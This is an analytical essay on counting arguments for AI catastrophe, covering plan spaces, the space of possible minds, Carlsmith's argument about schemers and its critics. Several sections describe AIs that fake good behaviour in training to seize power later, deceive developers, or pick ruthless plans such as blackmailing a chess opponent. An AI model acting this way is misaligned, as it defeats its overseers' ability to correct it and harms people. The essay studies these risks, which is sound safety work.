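The argument depends largely on considering only plans that succeed. Suppose that one written plan in 1,000 seizes resources on a dangerous scale. On a very hard task, these plans might succeed one time in a million and all others one time in a trillion. Then 99.9% of the successful plans would seize resources. On an easy task, plans that seize resources might succeed one time in five and all others one time in ten. Then only 0.2% of the successful plans would seize resources.

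These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Seizing resources can also make a plan less likely to succeed, because people resist. It clearly helps only a planner strong enough to overcome that resistance. The premises are therefore most plausible for extremely hard tasks and extremely capable planners, the cases Bensinger has in mind.

### A list of plans to cure cancer

In a 2021 debate about the difficulty of AI alignment, Yudkowsky tried to convince Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that consequentialism, or choosing actions for their effects, is present in anything that achieves hard goals. The 2022 post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth about what Yudkowsky meant.

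Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways hostile to human values, because consequentialism takes few bits to describe and human values take many.

Suppose that each additional bit of description halves a plan's probability, and that making a plan respect human values adds 100 bits. The plan is then $2^{100}$ times less likely than the same plan without those bits. This ratio doesn't depend on how many plans exist, but it does depend on the language used to describe them. In a language that already has a short expression for what people value, the addition might take only ten bits, and the ratio would fall to about 1,000. A language model trained on human writing can describe human values quite well, so it may have something like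 that short expression, but it wouldn't necessarily use it when planning.

An optimistic researcher in the dialogue would read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. The reply is that the researcher may not be able to tell which are unfriendly, and would have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when the space of plans is exponentially large. But if half the plans in a huge space were reasonable, about 50 of 100 random plans would be too, so his argument works only if reasonable plans are a tiny share of the space.

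Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument would imply that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster is dangerous, which is false. He also doubted that the argument held for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should count as a dangerous task, and why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at any particular level of difficulty.

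One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is difficult, because mathematics is so isolated. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis worked out with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof passed Lean's check, and no disaster followed. This supports the suggestion for mathematics but is little evidence about tasks that involve laboratories, money and other people.

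Another commenter defended the argument even for chess. A program looking for the plan most likely to win might suggest asking the opposing grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to hint that it knows about his affair and make him lose on purpose. Ngo accepted that a more agentic system would do better on many tasks, but he thought a less agentic one could still do very well. If developers stop at the first system that is good enough, they won't necessarily get the kind that would perform best.

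Ngo therefore wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. He hoped it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He argued that evolution had selected people strongly for acting in the world and hardly at all for mathematics, so an AI might beat them at intellectual work while being less agentic. Yudkowsky thought intelligence and agency were too closely linked for that to happen. They disagreed about which abilities training produces first, and listing the possible plans can't settle that.

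### Shares and sizes

Suppose that 99% of the successful plans are harmful under the base distribution. A generator that makes each harmless plan 99 times as likely, compared with the harmful ones, produces harmful plans half the time. If it favours harmless plans 9,900-fold, only about 1% of its successful plans are harmful. In general, if h is the harmful share under the base distribution and the generator favours harmless plans k-fold, the probability of a harmful plan is

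$$\frac{h}{h + k(1-h)}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the space, so a million plans and $10^{1000}$ plans give the same answer if h and k are the same. The next table shows how many bits of favouring each share requires.

| Harmless share of successful plans | Bits for a 50% chance of harm | Bits for a 1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 27 |
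| 1 in $10^{30}$ | 100 | 106 |

A generator can also favour harmful plans. If developers reward only success, and ruthless plans succeed more often, training may push k below one.

The harmless share of plans can shrink as plans get longer. Suppose that half the ways of carrying out each step are harmless, and that one harmful step makes the whole plan harmful. With 100 steps, only one plan in $2^{100}$ is harmless. But a generator that picks a harmless way 99.9% of the time at each step will produce a harmless plan about 90% of the time. Doubling the number of ways to carry out each step, with half of them still harmless, makes the space $2^{100}$ times as large, but the chance of a harmless plan stays at about 90% if the generator still picks a harmless way 99.9% of the time.

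This generator is dangerous on long tasks because each step adds another chance of error. Over 10,000 steps, it would almost certainly make a harmful choice somewhere. A planner that could notice and undo its mistakes would do better.

### Can learned judgement supply 33 bits?

Commenters on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also disagreed about how hard it is to supply the missing selection. One saw no great difference between 1% of plans being good and 0.00000001%, because finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and 33 in the second. If people can tell good plans from bad ones, a neural network can learn to imitate their judgements, and training can then push a planner towards plans the network rates as good.

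Another commenter objected that people would almost never see a good plan. If one plan in 100 million is good and judging each takes ten hours, finding a good one would take about 100,000 years. (At the original figure of one in ten billion, it would take more than 11 million years.) A judge who rejected every plan would give the network nothing to learn from.

The first commenter answered that people can compare bad plans. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like one, so they didn't have to wait for a perfect backflip. People could also point out which part of a plan was bad. Such feedback makes the search far easier if better-looking plans lead gradually to good ones.

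The sceptic doubted that they would. Anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but building one that never crashes had proved hard. A Go program that loses 99.999% of its games may lack some basic ability, and rewarding its rare wins may not teach it that ability. Likewise, if a planner proposes ruthless plans because those are the ones it can make work, the few harmless plans it produces may succeed by luck.

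A third commenter pointed out that judges make mistakes. If there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one and the judge approves one harmful plan in a million, the judge will approve $10^{44}$ harmful plans for every good one. The optimist replied that people can double-check. If each check approves one harmful plan in 128, it provides 7 bits of selection, so five independent checks provide 35 bits. But checks by people with the same blind spots aren't independent, so the fifth may add almost nothing.

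The optimist thought that 33 bits was far too low, and gave even odds that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. That isn't absurd, since training a large network on many comparisons can supply a lot of selection. But people's comparisons select for plans that look good to them, so they can supply thousands of bits of selection against obvious harm without supplying any against harm that nobody notices.

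### What real generators favour

The argument's weakest premise is that current machine learning produces things more like random plans than like human ones. Bensinger expected this to hold even for systems trained to imitate people, because something can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't resemble a cloud. He thought human plans are relatively safe because of a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or build something else that restricts a powerful AI to harmless plans.

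The argument concerns the plans a system generates, and a good imitator of human plans generates human-like plans even if it is internally unlike a person. Human plans are also the product of a search for something else, since natural selection produced the brains that make them. Pope, a critic of counting arguments, took this as evidence that such searches don't yield something like random plans.

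Imitation is less reassuring for tasks that nobody has done. To get a plan for whole-brain emulation, developers would probably have to reward systems for results as well as train them on human examples. Those rewards could favour steps that work over steps people would find acceptable. The starting distribution would still be very different from Bensinger's, but the rewards might move it away from the human one.

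As of 2026, models can write long proofs that random choices would almost never produce, which shows that a generator can favour rare candidates enormously. Anyone reasoning only from the share of arguments that are valid would have predicted that models couldn't do this. However, developers can check proofs and reward the correct ones, whereas they have no comparable test for whether a plan that takes years to carry out will harm anyone.

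Bensinger could have made the more modest claim that an AI's plans will differ from human plans more than people's plans differ from each other. That is plausible, and it is a reason for caution when an AI has much more power than any person. But it doesn't imply that harmful plans are as common among the AI's successful plans as among random ones, so it can't support his confidence.

### The space of possible minds

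The argument about minds also starts from their variety. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. There could be up to about $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ of them, a number with around 301 billion digits. In the passages that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky writes that any claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true.

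This argument is a good reply to someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. One possible exception would refute that claim, and nobody has shown that an exception is impossible. It also supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants.

Even here, the number makes the argument look stronger than it is. The chances aren't independent, and adding more minds can't make an impossible thing possible. None of the $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ minds will find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. Yudkowsky allowed for this by speaking of logically consistent properties, but a list of possible descriptions doesn't show which properties a powerful mind can consistently have.

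One also can't infer from the count which mind developers will build. Some setting opens the silent lock, but that is no reason to think a burglar's next try will open it. Getting from "some mind has this goal" to "our AI will probably have it" requires knowing how the development process selects minds.

Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI skip this step, and compares their reasoning to the creationist argument about improbable proteins. Gyges's main evidence is a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges reads this as a warning that developers may in effect pick goals at random.

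The 2013 sentence is only a conditional, and it may well be true. It would support a forecast if Yudkowsky also had good reason to think that developers can't steer an AI's goals. But Gyges is right that the size of the space can't provide this reason, and that Yudkowsky often emphasises size anyway. In his later reference page on orthogonality, he repeats the point with minds a million bits long and calls it weighty.

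Gyges also points out that a mind drawn literally at random would be harmless. It corresponds to a large untrained neural network, which outputs noise. Any mind that could threaten people must be the product of heavy selection. So far, that selection has relied on huge amounts of data about people, and each new system has mostly resembled earlier ones. Gyges concludes that developers are searching outward from minds they already have, and can study the region of the space they are in.

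Gyges doesn't claim that AI is safe. Training on pure mathematics or on contests between programs could produce a system with few human-like values, and researchers could misjudge how large a step they have taken. In Gyges's view, these risks are reasons to study particular training methods, whereas a warning based on the size of the whole space would stay the same however much researchers learned.

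Some people at MIRI have recommended genetically enhancing human intelligence before building superintelligent AI. Gyges finds it odd that they expect structure to help when people modify human brains but seem to ignore structure in AI. They could reasonably answer that a slightly modified human brain keeps nearly all of its inherited motives, while a neural network acquires its motives in training. That answer compares two ways of producing a mind and doesn't rely on the number of possible minds.

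### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith discussed a more specific counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later, which he calls schemers. A model needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards without scheming, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training is the best way to pursue it. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

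Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument. He says there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. He also notes that training might actively work against schemers. That could quickly overcome even a ratio of $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals to each non-schemer-like goal, because halving the odds of a schemer 100 times would cancel it out.

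Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by using the same form of argument to reach a false conclusion. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can give any answers on them. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

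One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 training sums right has about 430 million digits. A random one of these functions would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any new sum right, yet the trained network learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

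Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but do badly on others. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored under 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. They lay close to the path that ordinary training followed, yet ordinary training reached a network that scored 98.5% on new examples. Training passed by many bad solutions because it doesn't pick at random among networks that fit.

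Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with a paradox about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is one third if you pick both ends of the line at random on the circle, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

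"Random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean drawing with equal probability from a list of sentences that describe goals, a list of behaviours, or a list of settings of a neural network. The 2026 post accepts that counting the items on such a list provides some evidence, but less the further the list is from how developers train AI.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable list unless a lot of specific information about people were built into it. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism more intelligent than a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs quite readily. Training on human data and human feedback may similarly supply a lot of specific information about people.

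The commenter illustrated the importance of training with what he called the first numbers that came to mind. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in $10^{9999}$, rising to about 20% after training on human data and perhaps 50% after further training. On those numbers, the original count has almost no bearing on the final estimate.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low figure. They also doubt that AIs have separate inner goals at all. They give the example of a hospital program that looks at many proposed plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that with more plans to choose from, the program would pick something silly, such as cleaning the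 room forever instead of operating, rather than blackmail. This is plausible for a program that picks from a language model's suggestions, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can predict the effects of its actions and build its own plans.

### Counting settings instead of functions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the overfitting example relies on counting functions, when one should count the parameter settings, or programs, that compute them. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and a huge number of settings can produce the same function.

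Suppose a network's parameters take up 8 million bits, and bits it doesn't use can have any value. Memorising the training examples takes 4 million bits and leaves 4 million to determine the answers to everything else, so $2^{4,000,000}$ settings of the parameters memorise the examples. A simple rule that gives the same training answers takes only 1,000 bits and leaves 7,999,000 unused, so $2^{7,999,000}$ settings compute the rule, which is $2^{3,999,000}$ times as many as memorise the examples.

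This way of counting strongly favours networks that generalise, so the argument no longer predicts overfitting. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, concluded that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free. He thought the argument about goals still held on this view, because the instruction to pursue whatever some random bits describe is short, and nearly everything those bits could describe would be a bad goal.

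This is a good answer to the claim that every counting argument predicts overfitting. But it makes the argument about schemers much harder to complete, because it requires estimating how many settings of a real network produce each kind of goal, and nobody understands large networks well enough to do that. A network may also have no separate place to store a goal, in which case choosing a goal's bits at random is a poor model of how the network acquires one. Running time matters too, since a deceiver needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its story. Byrnes accepts that deception takes this extra computation but thinks it may be a tiny consideration.

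An experiment by Langosco and colleagues is more informative than counting possible goals. They trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right and ignored it. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training games largely fixed this. A vast number of strange goals would have fitted both sets of training games, but the program learned a simple wrong goal from the first set and roughly the right one from the second.

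### The lottery ticket

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the counting argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine aliens who care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests, and argue that most other species wouldn't choose to live like that because there are so many other ways to be. They compare this to predicting that a lottery ticket won't win. They argue that, in the same way, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people.

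A reader who quoted this passage in *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread*, a LessWrong page about the book, thought a narrow target was some reason to expect developers to miss, but not enough to conclude that they would. The comparison with a lottery obscures this gap, because a lottery's organisers make every ticket equally likely to win. Developers may do their work badly, but they don't choose an AI at random, since they train it, test it and change the training when they dislike the result.

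Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges takes "vanishingly unlikely" as a sign that they are comparing the sizes of two sets, but it is also an ordinary English expression, so the wording alone is weak evidence of that. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim needs evidence about every training method that developers might use, which a count of possible preferences doesn't provide.

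The book's main argument about training is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a mixture of drives that only loosely matches that standard. According to a page of answers to common questions on the book's website, even wanting children isn't quite the same as caring about genetic fitness. The page's short answer to why an AI would pursue anything but the target of its training is that there are many ways to perform well in training.

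Unlike the lottery ticket, the evolution analogy is a real case in which selection for one thing produced minds that want others. But it is only one case, and natural selection couldn't look at people's motives or change the environment to correct them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 reply to the book, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on such comparisons instead of offering a theory that data could refute. Tests like the coin experiment could help, because researchers can change the training and see whether the learned goal changes.

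### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Byrnes gave a reason why the coin experiment might not reassure us about more capable systems. The program that ran to the right lost points whenever the coin was somewhere else, so better training data could correct it. A capable schemer would notice where the coin was and collect it. Whatever it wanted in the long run, it would give correct answers during training, and rewarding those answers would create no pressure to change its goals.

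In the earlier formula, these rewards leave k at one. If a harmless goal and a harmful one lead to the same behaviour, training might apply thousands of bits of selection to that behaviour without favouring either goal. The outcome would then depend on which goals the system tends to form, and on whether it forms them before it is capable of scheming. A system that already has the goal of being helpful when it becomes able to deceive its developers has no reason to deceive them.

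Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. On the strongest reading of this claim, a system with false beliefs about the world will make mistakes whatever its goals are, so training for success tends to correct those beliefs. Nothing corrects a bad goal in the same way unless the goal affects the system's observable behaviour. Gyges calls this argument better than the one from the size of mind-space, but still a counting argument, because Yudkowsky also appeals to the "unbounded degrees of freedom" in goals.

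The argument needs only two possible goals, one harmless and one harmful, if an AI with either would behave identically throughout its training. Developers would have to distinguish the two in some other way, such as by examining the network's internal activity or testing the AI when it can't detect that anyone is watching.
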